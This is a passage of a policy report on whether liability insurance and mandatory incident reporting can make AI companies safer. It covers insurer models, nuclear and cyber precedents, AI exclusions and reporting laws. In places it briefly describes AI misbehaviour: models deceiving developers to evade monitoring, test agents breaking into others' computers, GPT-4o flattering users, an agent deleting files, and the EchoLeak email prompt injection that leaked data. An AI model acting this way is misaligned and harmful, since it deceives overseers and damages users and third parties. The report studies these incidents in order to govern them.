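Suppose k is 50. If the insurer expects 200 claims, the company's own record has a weight of 200/250, or 0.8. If the company has only 100 claims, the insurer forecasts 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120 for the following year, and the part of the premium that pays for claims falls by 40 percent. If the insurer expects one claim, the weight is 1/51, or about 0.02. A year without accidents then lowers the forecast from 1 claim to 0.98, and the same part of the premium falls by 2 percent.

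The invented company falls between these cases. With 12 expected claims, its claims record has a weight of 12/62, or 0.19. If it repairs the agent and has no claims the next year, its premium falls from $300,000 to about $242,000. After three clean years the weight is 36/86, or 0.42, and the premium is about $174,000. But the company releases a new version every month, so by then much of the record would concern versions that nobody uses. The problem is worse for a developer that buys cover against a catastrophe, because the insurer expects far less than one claim and the weight is practically zero.

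The rest of the price depends on class averages and on what the company tells the insurer. For AI, even the averages are doubtful because insurers have seen few losses and the products change quickly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect conventional actuarial models to lag behind the technology in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report written with insurers and staff of AI laboratories. They suggest that insurers use performance evaluation scores in place of claims data. An insurer could run an agent through thousands of simulated tasks and count the failures without waiting for claims.

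Running an agent on simulated tasks is a good way to learn about common failures, but it becomes expensive for rare ones. To see 200 deletions by the hypothetical company's agent, an insurer would have to run about 2 million tasks, nearly as many as customers run in a year. Testers need far fewer tasks if they correctly guess which conditions cause failures and concentrate on those, but the simulated tasks still have to resemble the real ones.

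### Trout's model of what insurance does to safety

Cristian Trout has set out the fullest theory of when insurers make AI companies safer. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that provides AI insurance. He says he did the research before he joined and without the company's funding, but the company would benefit if governments adopted his proposals.

Trout's model compares how much care a company takes with and without insurance. Suppose a developer ought to spend $10 million a year on safety, but competition has pushed its spending down to $6 million. It buys insurance and cuts spending to $4 million, because the insurer now bears part of any loss. The insurer's inspections and conditions then raise spending to $9 million. The developer is now safer than it was without insurance, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. If the insurer had raised spending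 only to $5 million, the developer would be less safe than before it bought the policy, and the effect would be a net hazard.

Insurers can therefore have a net regulatory effect only if companies were taking too little care to begin with. Trout sees less room for this effect in small accidents involving a company's own products, because customers who lose their files already take their business elsewhere. He sees far more room in disasters that hurt people who were never customers. He believes several pressures lead frontier developers to neglect such disasters. The developers are racing for market share, and safety research benefits competitors who did not pay for it. One developer's accident would damage the reputation of all of them, so each would like the others to pay for prevention. Start-up founders also tend to be optimistic, and the developer most willing to race ahead is probably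 the one that most underestimates the danger.

Developers may also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages they owe. Suppose a developer is worth $1 billion and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident. It can lose only what it has, so it expects to lose $10 million a year. A precaution that costs $8 million a year and halves the chance would save it only $5 million, so it has no reason to pay for it. If the law requires it to carry $2 billion of insurance, the premium must cover expected claims of $20 million a year. The precaution reduces those claims by $10 million, so the developer gains by adopting the precaution if the insurer passes on the saving.

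This works only if the insurer knows whether the developer has taken the precaution. The insurer cannot learn this from claims, because in 99 years out of 100 there are none, so it has to inspect. If it cannot distinguish a careful developer from a careless one, it will charge both the same, and taking the precaution will not lower a developer's premium. The premium also reflects only the first $2 billion of a $10 billion loss.

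Trout expects insurers to inspect seriously when they have a lot to lose. People in the industry told him that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. He also thinks specialized insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their policyholders own, do better than investor-owned companies. A mutual's owners benefit directly when losses fall, know their industry, and can put pressure on careless members.

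### Two kinds of compulsory insurance

Trout uses the model to compare two laws that would require AI companies to buy insurance. Nobody has tried either, and his predictions rest on economic theory, experience in other industries and conversations with insurers.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier |
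| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent accidents | Named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may write many | Insurers may not exclude the named catastrophes |
| Who may sell cover | Almost any insurer, including one that the developer owns | Outside insurers with a high financial rating |
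| What Trout expects insurers to do | Compete on price and wait for claims | Form a dedicated body to model the risk and inspect developers |

He thinks the broad mandate would achieve very little. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it, and would spend little on each of their many small customers. The largest developers would use pure captives, insurance companies that a firm owns to insure itself. A captive does what its parent wants, so it would be a poor inspector.

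The narrow mandate has the opposite problem, because insurers may refuse to sell the cover. Based on his conversations, Trout expects a few insurers to offer limits of several hundred million dollars for an annual premium of about 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which the biggest developers could pay if any insurer would sell it.

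Trout proposes that frontier developers form a mutual. They would pay premiums according to their risk and activity, share the cost of safety research, and lend the mutual some of their engineers. If they refused, the government could force insurers to cover them through a joint underwriting association, a pool in which many insurers share a risk that none wants to take alone. Trout expects such a pool to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent losses, though still more than ordinary insurers would.

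A single insurer for the whole industry keeps the benefit of its own safety research, but under a negligence rule it may not want that research to succeed. A better safety method could become industry custom, leaving every policyholder that had not adopted it open to lawsuits. Trout acknowledges that such an insurer might help the worst companies reach the usual standard without trying to improve the standard itself. That is one of his reasons for preferring strict liability.

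### The nuclear insurers

Trout's main example is American nuclear power. In the early years, electric utilities were reluctant to build reactors, partly because they could not buy affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance, made clear who would be liable, and provided government money for losses beyond the insured amount. Insurers responded by forming the pool now known as American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which has a monopoly on some of the compulsory cover.

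The pool employs its own engineers. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes how they carry out onsite inspections that give underwriters information for setting premiums, recommend ways to reduce the probability and consequences of a loss, and help investigate claims. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering* adds that they review operational events, so they can learn from what went wrong at a plant even when nobody makes a claim.

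According to Trout, the inspections determine an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's basic premium. ANI uses this method because nuclear accidents are too rare for experience rating, and Trout wants similar pricing for AI. He cites research showing that the factor correlates with the reports of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that usually keeps the index private. The correlation suggests that ANI's engineers can tell good plants from bad ones, but it does not show that the surcharge makes a bad plant improve.

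The insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study worked backward from their premiums and found that they were allowing for about one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report in 1975 had estimated one in every 20,000 years. When the NRC later reviewed what had happened at reactors, the insurers' figure was closer. But insurers also charge more when they are unsure, so the high premiums may partly reflect uncertainty rather than accurate forecasting.

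Reactor operators also have reasons to watch one another. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that if an accident exhausts the primary insurance, the operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme contribute to a second fund of about $15 billion, or about $158 million per reactor. A separate mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), insures its members against other nuclear risks. According to the rating agency AM Best, NEIL has its own loss-prevention department and can require each member to pay up to 10 times its annual premium. It has never done so. To make sure members could pay, NEIL requires them to have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral, which AI start-ups that are still losing money might find difficult.

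Insurers stayed in the nuclear market after its worst American accident, although they withdrew from terrorism cover after 2001. American Nuclear Insurers, an insurance pool, gave immediate financial help after Three Mile Island in 1979 and then raised its maximum limit to $160 million, according to its own history. But Trout reports that, after inflation, the limit has not grown substantially since 1957, so the pool has never risked more than a small part of the cost of a major disaster.

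*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives insurers considerable credit for a fall of more than 90 percent in critical safety incidents at American reactors. The insurers may deserve some of that credit. But American Nuclear Insurers describes its inspections as a supplement to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and all three worked on the same plants during the same years. Reactors also change more slowly than AI models. An engineer can return to a plant a year later and find largely the same machinery, whereas an AI developer may have replaced its model several times.

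### Damage control

*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, is the leading argument against the idea that insurers can act as regulators. They accept that insurers limit moral hazard, but think this only reduces a problem that insurance itself creates. In the example of the developer whose insurance led it to cut safety spending from $6 million to $4 million, an insurer that gets spending back up to $5 million has undone half of the cut, and the public would still be safer if the developer had no insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz think insurers nearly always achieve no more than this kind of partial repair. They also regard deductibles as an absence of insurance, since the policyholder bears that part of the loss itself.

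Abraham and Schwarcz doubt that insurers have much reason to go further. If an insurer pays for research that shows companies how to prevent losses, competitors that didn't pay for it can offer those companies cheaper policies. Insurers in a growing market may also charge too little to win customers. Some help policyholders avoid lawsuits by ticking boxes or hiding information, which reduces claims but not harm. However, they accept that specialized insurers can be effective, which is one reason Trout recommends them.

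Schwarcz later studied cyber insurance with Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar at Tufts University. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a meeting that the US Department of Homeland Security held in October 2012 to encourage the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped insurers would use their claims data to learn which security measures worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them. The market grew, but insurers never did this on any scale.

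Insurers could not easily examine a large company's computer systems, so they sent out long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Process audits have the same weakness. Insurers learned so little from the answers that most based premiums on revenue and industry, so improving security usually did not lower a company's premium.

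Insurers learned less from claims than the government had hoped. Many victims of cyberattacks never reported them, and attackers changed their methods when companies improved their defenses. A sudden increase in ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until somebody pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers also lost useful information. They often supply lawyers to oversee the investigation after an attack, and the lawyers sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were missing, in case the victims use the findings in court.

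Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to be worse for many kinds of AI. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim and the insurer may never find out that AI was involved. Experts disagree about which safeguards work, and few insurers employ people who could test a model. Insurers that try to test models may lose business, because brokers and clients prefer a quick assessment. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to manage risks such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are hard to hide and may become frequent enough to count. For other AI risks, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests.

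### Trout's replies

Trout agrees that insurers could fail in this way, but he thinks AI is easier to test than earlier risks. Testers can attack a working AI system quite cheaply, but they can't cause a meltdown at a real power station to see what would happen. Cyber insurers have also improved. They now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on annual questionnaires, and they have agreed to require certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication. Trout wants AI insurers to use tests and continuous monitoring and to require minimum safety standards from the start.

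He also argues that crude premiums are better than nothing. An insurer that knows only a company's revenue, its industry and how widely it uses AI can still charge more as the company does more business. That gives developers a reason to deploy risky systems less widely, even if it gives them no reason to make each system safer. Cyber insurance has been profitable overall, which suggests that these rough measures predict total losses fairly well.

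Schwarcz and Wolff would not dispute the profits, but they argue that an insurer can stay solvent by charging careful and careless companies the same, and Trout mostly concedes this in reply. If two developers with the same revenue pay the same premium, the premium can't show which one's safety procedures work or expose a bad audit, though it may slow down an industry that is growing too fast.

Trout accepts that a liability insurer can cut its costs either by preventing accidents or by having lawyers make them harder to prove in court, and that some cyber insurers have done the second. He wants laws that require companies to disclose incidents, and strict liability for catastrophes, so that companies gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness. Schwarcz and Wolff also want disclosure, and would like regulators to collect the information now. Trout thinks regulators face the same obstacle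 as insurers, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers. His mutual would be better informed if it borrowed those people, but its inspectors would be examining the companies that own it. He replies that no single company would control the board.

### What insurers sold in late 2026

More than 90 percent of the AI losses that insurers cover fall under ordinary business policies that do not mention AI, according to the insurance broker Aon, cited in a Wall Street Journal article republished as Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers call this silent cover. They have not priced the AI risk, so no policyholder gets a lower premium for managing it well.

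Many insurers are now preparing to exclude AI from their coverage. The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that much of the American industry uses. In 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover injury and damage to other people. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's summary of them. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. Another removes only the coverage for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or finished work.

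More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington research institute. State regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the requests by April. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative-AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. The two counts are compatible because one insurer may file in every state, and 2,369 filings is about 48 per state.

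These numbers measure how many insurers want the option to exclude AI, not how many policies exclude it. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. A Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusions told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. AIG said it automatically adopts the standard forms. The broker Marsh has warned insurers that if they impose AI exclusions, it will advise clients to go elsewhere.

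Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. In 2025, Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion that removes coverage for liability from any use or development of AI. It applies to policies covering professional mistakes and the decisions of directors. If the company in the invented example had a policy like that, it would have to compensate its 12 customers itself. That would give it a stronger reason to repair the agent, as long as it could afford the payments, but the insurer would have no reason to inspect it. If a company doesn't have enough money, an exclusion leaves its customers with less compensation and no inspector.

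Companies can buy policies that explicitly cover AI, but the limits are low. CSIS found that specialty products offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. The reinsurer Munich Re sells up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total. Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion settlement, 30 times the $50 million limit, from its own funds. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that billions of dollars of cover for these liabilities does not exist.

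Some of the insurers that do sell AI cover examine the technology closely. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgage applications before insuring its performance. According to the Journal, specialist insurers often run simulations to estimate how likely a system is to make errors, in effect auditing the technology. These evaluations are the strongest evidence that insurers can examine what process auditors tend to miss. But the coverage limits on these policies are well below the $100 million at which, according to Trout, a policy starts to get disproportionate attention.

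Other insurers still rely on forms. Underwriters at Beazley ask structured questions about how a company governs its use of AI, much as cyber insurers asked about security. Companies that want cover have an incentive to give reassuring answers. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues would like insurers to test systems regularly and to demand a proper technical investigation before settling any large claim. They also suggest using existing audit reports to speed up decisions about cover. This would save money, but the auditor's mistakes could then affect the price, as they could with a discount for passing an audit.

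The wording of AI policies creates another gap. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model, used for its declared purpose, so a company that releases 12 versions a year may have to tell its insurer about each one. Other policies exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. They recommend excluding losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, because one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once. This would protect insurers from ruin, but a deployer's premium would then not reflect the reliability of the model it chose.

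CSIS concludes that insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing from it. CSIS wants the government to collect data on AI incidents, cover extreme losses beyond what insurers can pay, and license independent verifiers who would give insurers reliable information about AI systems. California's SB 813 already provides for such verifiers. Insurers could make the verifiers' work more useful by comparing the verdicts with later insurance claims.

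David Sacks suggested another use for insurance in connection with the White House accord on internal controls. If a company's staff had reported a safety problem under the accord, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover the company's directors against later lawsuits. Directors would then have a strong reason to act on such reports, but also a reason to discourage staff from writing them.

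Anthropic warned investors in its filing for a public share sale, quoted by the National Law Review, that even the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also said it may be unable to buy some kinds of AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies list risks broadly in these filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about the insurance market, since Anthropic is one of the few companies large enough to have asked for that much cover.

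## The case for mandatory incident reporting

Insurers that exclude AI from their policies receive no claims about it, and courts learn only about harms that lead to lawsuits. A reporting law requires companies to tell a public authority when their systems fail in specified ways, even if no insurer covers the failure and nobody sues, so that officials can look for patterns and act on them.

In September 2024 Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how California should govern the most capable AI models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) answered that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, so governments need a way to learn about harm after companies release their models. They thought existing regulators could deal with some of the reported problems, and that officials should also look for problems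 no regulator has the power to address.

### What reports add to lawsuits and claims

An authority that collects reports from many companies can notice failures that look like bad luck to each one. In the invented example of the agent that deletes files, a competitor with a hundredth of the traffic would receive about one complaint a year. If 40 competitors of that size reported their complaints, the authority would have about 40 accounts of the same fault a year. Auditors would be less likely to spot the pattern, because they read only their own clients' records.

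*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) compares the groups that already collect information about AI incidents. Volunteers who run public databases rely on news stories and voluntary company disclosures. Developers have detailed logs but keep them private, and have little reason to publish unflattering findings. Governments can demand the details and combine them across companies. Even a developer's own monitoring misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

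Reports can also arrive much sooner than verdicts or changes in insurance premiums. Under SB 53, a developer has at most 15 days to report an incident. Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies took 15 months to settle, without a trial. A company that releases a new version every month would have replaced its model 15 times in that time. Insurers typically revise a premium once a year.

Finally, reports can include failures that hurt nobody. Suppose the agent deletes a hospital's records and a backup restores them within minutes. The hospital has no loss to sue over or claim on insurance, but the company's auditor would want to know about the failure because the next customer may not have a backup.

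Self-driving cars show how a legal duty to report can improve incident data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends mainly on press coverage. The database listed 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025, with an average delay of 170 days. California law, by contrast, requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report its collisions. The state also has figures for the miles these cars drive, so analysts can calculate collisions per mile. They can't tell from the AI Incident Database alone whether a rise in incidents means more dangerous cars, more driving or more press attention.

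An AI reporting law would need to collect an equivalent of mileage, such as the number of tasks performed. If one developer reports two incidents in a billion tasks and another reports one in 10 million, the second has fewer incidents but an incident rate 50 times higher. The reporting form that Sidhu and colleagues propose has a space for the number of users affected, but none for the number of people who used the system.

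### Who must report what

The table draws on Sidhu and colleagues, the survey *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) and, for Illinois, CSIS. New York's RAISE Act regulates the same kind of developer as California's SB 53 and uses California's definition of a critical safety incident.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline and recipient |
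|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, to the state's Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants | A "serious incident" | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise; to national authorities, or to the EU's AI Office for some providers |
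| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models that the EU regards as posing systemic risk | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" under the act, with staged deadlines in the Code; to the AI Office |

Schwab and colleagues argue that a reporting duty needs an authority to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline and a penalty. If one is missing, the authority cannot enforce the duty. Article 73 of the EU AI Act has all four, including fines for providers that fail to report. Article 55 carries the same fines but sets no deadline, so it is unclear when a late provider has broken the law. The Code of Practice sets deadlines, but only for companies that sign it. The survey excluded the United States and so did not cover California's SB 53. That law seems to have all four parts, because it names a recipient, triggers and deadlines,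 and California can fine companies that break it.

Differences between these rules were among the industry's objections to SB 53. Fortune (2025) quoted Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who warned of "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that start-ups could not afford to navigate. New York reduced the problem by borrowing California's definition, and a developer that files within 72 hours meets both California's ordinary deadline and Illinois's. The cost of reporting falls on developers of frontier models, and few start-ups train them.

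### What the thresholds leave out

California's definition of a critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage). Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Finally, the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

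Under this definition, deception is the only trigger that requires a report before anyone is harmed. A developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if the thieves had not yet used them to injure anybody. It also would not have to report that an agent had broken into another company's computers, as several did during tests in 2026, unless the agent had also deceived the developer or somebody had come to harm.

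An earlier version of New York's act set a much higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The new definition therefore covers some events that a casualty count would have missed.

The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm but sets a lower threshold for it. One death is enough, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. The definition also covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a teenager died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, a provider covered by the EU rules might have to report the death, but a developer in California probably would not, unless the state treated the conversations as a loss of control.

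None of these rules would cover the invented company. It has not trained a frontier model, and sorting documents is not obviously a high-risk use. Even if it were, 240 customers losing files in separate accidents would probably not amount to serious harm to property. Process auditors could learn a lot from such failures, because they are frequent enough to show which controls work. Some researchers want companies to report every incident, however small, so that authorities can notice when small harms add up to a serious one. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this would mean more work for companies and for officials who may have to read each report by hand.

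Authorities would also have to combine reports across providers. Schwab and colleagues found no rule in the 20 jurisdictions they studied that gives anyone this job. If the same fault appeared in three companies' models, each company could report its own part, and no official would have a duty to compare the reports.

### Why near misses stay voluntary

None of the 20 jurisdictions in that survey, which include the EU, Britain, India, Japan and Brazil, has a frontier developer of its own. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report a near miss in any of them, and many do not even require reports of actual harm. Eight, including Canada and Switzerland, have no reporting rule for serious AI incidents. Only EU law already requires developers to report such incidents, and France and Germany rely entirely on it.

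Governments that ask for AI incident reports often use channels that already existed for data breaches, cyberattacks or suspicious payments. Officials know how these channels work and already have power over the companies that use them. But the channels still have their original reporting criteria, so a company may not have to report even a very dangerous AI failure if it didn't expose personal data, interrupt a service or move money suspiciously.

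A near miss is also harder to define than an injury. If security software stops an agent from opening a forbidden file, that could be a near miss or a control working as intended. Large developers may see thousands of such events a day, so somebody has to decide which ones matter.

The EU Code defines near misses but leaves the developer to decide which ones require action. The developer has to act only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the event materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. South Korea's guidance for financial companies instead asks them to report immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the financial system has happened or may happen, without first assessing how important it is. But the guidance is voluntary and has no penalty.

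If reporting is voluntary, the developers who can see a problem also decide whether anyone else hears about it. Gomez and colleagues, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, call this detection asymmetry. They compared California's SB 53 with the EU AI Act and found no duty to report near misses in either. SB 53's deception trigger comes close, because it requires a report even if nobody has been hurt, but it covers only one kind of warning sign.

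The survey may have missed some rules, especially those about warnings rather than accidents, because it searched for duties using an international definition of a serious incident that is based on harm.

### What a report needs to contain

An incident report that gives only the date and the damage doesn't show an auditor what she should have checked. She needs to know which version of the system failed, what it did, why, and which control should have prevented it.

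The version matters because the parts of an AI product can change separately, including the model, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding (ordinary software that connects the model to users and tools). Ezell and colleagues recommend that reports identify the exact version of the model and of the whole system, so that investigators can group incidents with the same source and rerun the system under the same conditions. If the invented company reported 12 claims without version numbers, nobody could tell whether they came from one bad release or from every release that year.

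Investigators need activity logs to find out what happened. These logs record all inputs and outputs of the model and its scaffolding, including web pages the agent read, any reasoning it wrote down, and its instructions to other software. Because logs often contain private information, Ezell and colleagues propose that companies put redacted extracts in the report and keep the full logs for investigators.

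Often the full logs no longer exist. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Under the 30-day default, a customer who discovered after six weeks that an agent had emptied a folder would find the logs already deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making financial decisions or buying things with a user's account.

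They sort possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the product, contextual factors from the task and its surroundings, and what they call cognitive errors from how the agent handles information. In the invented example, the agent's error was to treat two folders as one. The contextual factors were the similar names and the agent's permission to delete files. One system factor was scaffolding that let the agent delete the files without confirmation. The company can't choose its customers' folder names, but it can withdraw the permission or require confirmation.

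EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little outsiders can learn without this evidence. Copilot is an AI assistant with access to a user's email. In 2025, security researchers found that an attacker could make it reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had missed the malicious email and had not stopped the data from leaving. They could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's or had recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. They also lacked the evidence to judge whether the fix was adequate.

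Logs cannot always show why a model acted as it did. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can read it, but this reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

An auditor most needs to know which control should have prevented the incident, and reporting forms cover this least directly. The form proposed by Sidhu and colleagues has a field for known safeguards but does not mark it as required, and it lists "governance or policy gaps" among the possible causes. An auditor would want the company to name the control and say whether staff had applied it. If they had skipped it, the last audit missed a lapse, and the auditor should sample more records. If they had applied it properly and the failure happened anyway, the control was badly designed, and a larger sample would not help.

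The invented company's control required each release to pass 500 test tasks, and staff followed it every time. A good report would show that the rule set the number of tasks but not their content, and that no task involved two folders with similar names. The auditor could then require some tasks to include such folders, and other auditors could do the same if the authority circulated the finding.

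Some failures are harder to match with a control. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. The company later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination. An auditor who checked that staff had tested and approved each change could have found every record in order.

Companies cannot establish all of this within 72 hours or even 15 days. The European Commission's draft form starts with simple questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the final analysis for a later report. Sidhu and colleagues want each series of reports to carry one reference number and companies to mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. An auditor should therefore wait for the final report before rewriting a test, but she could ask about similar controls as soon as the first report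 arrives.

### Whether a report reopens the audit

Even an excellent report changes no audit unless somebody reads the two together. The current rules mostly leave this to chance.

The EU Code comes closest to requiring companies to revisit their assessment procedures after an incident. Companies that sign it describe their methods in a safety framework and make the case for each model in a model report. If a company has reasonable grounds to think that an event has materially undermined that case, it must update one of these documents. An incident can therefore lead to a change in procedure, but the company decides whether the event was serious enough. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate and take corrective action, which can lead to a repair without anyone asking why an earlier assessment approved the system.

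SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company will revisit it, including any criteria that trigger an update. A developer could make every reportable incident a trigger or leave incidents out. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, while the developer remains responsible for the framework. New York has adopted California's definition of an incident, but that definition does not determine who must act on a report.

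Illinois has the best opportunity of the three states to check audits against incident reports, because it will have outside auditors from 2028. The act requires developers to report incidents, so an auditor assessing compliance can check whether each report arrived within 72 hours, but this is another check of procedure. To use the report's contents, the auditor would have to look up what the previous year's auditor concluded about the control that failed.

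California's SB 813 would have required certifiers to plan to receive incident reports, but legislators dropped that requirement. An auditor in California could therefore approve a control in May and never hear that it failed in June, even if the developer reported the failure to the state. Legislators could require developers to send each report to their auditors. The auditors would then have to state whether their last opinion covered the failed control and whether they still stand by it.

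The recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November 2026 would expand incident reporting, require companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News. A report could then have consequences within hours. But a shutdown would affect only the model, not the audit that approved it, and the announcement did not specify which additional incidents companies would have to report.

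Regulators would also need the expertise to analyze the evidence they receive. Ezell and colleagues worry that regulators may lack that expertise and that nobody else will see the confidential evidence. They suggest publishing parts of the data or regular summaries of trends so that outsiders can check the regulators' work.

### Aviation's confidential reports

CSIS has proposed a national database with one voluntary and one compulsory track, housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, also sponsored the CSIS research. However, the idea has much wider support, including from insurers, staff of AI laboratories, and Schwarcz and Wolff, who otherwise doubt that insurers can regulate AI.

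The voluntary track copies the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that regulates pilots. A pilot or air traffic controller who makes a mistake, such as flying at the wrong altitude, can report it to NASA in confidence, and NASA removes identifying details. Filing a report also gives some protection from FAA penalties, although not for crimes or accidents. Pilots therefore have a good reason to report near misses that the FAA would otherwise never hear about. CSIS says the system receives tens of thousands of reports a year.

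CSIS proposes a similar bargain for AI companies, which would receive confidentiality and a safe harbor in return for reporting incidents. NIST could start the program without new legislation, and insurers could use the accumulated reports to estimate how often different systems fail. India's guidelines for a national AI incident database also deliberately separate reporting from punishment, according to Schwab and colleagues.

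The design may not transfer easily to AI. Removing a name hides one pilot among thousands, but only a few companies build frontier models. The exact version number that Ezell and colleagues want in every report would identify the developer. If NIST removed the version, investigators could no longer group incidents by system. An auditor also could not tell from an anonymous report which company's control had failed, though she could still learn what to test for. The voluntary track would therefore be better at improving auditors' general standards than at correcting a particular audit.

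Aviation's safe harbor limits what the regulator can do to the pilot. If a safe harbor for AI companies also stopped injured customers from suing, a company could reduce its liability by filing a report.

CSIS argues that AI incidents are mostly safer to share than cyber incidents, because attackers gain nothing from learning that a system invented a medical billing code. This is true of ordinary mistakes but less true of flaws like EchoLeak, since a detailed description would have helped attackers until Microsoft fixed it. NIST would need to delay publishing some reports, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

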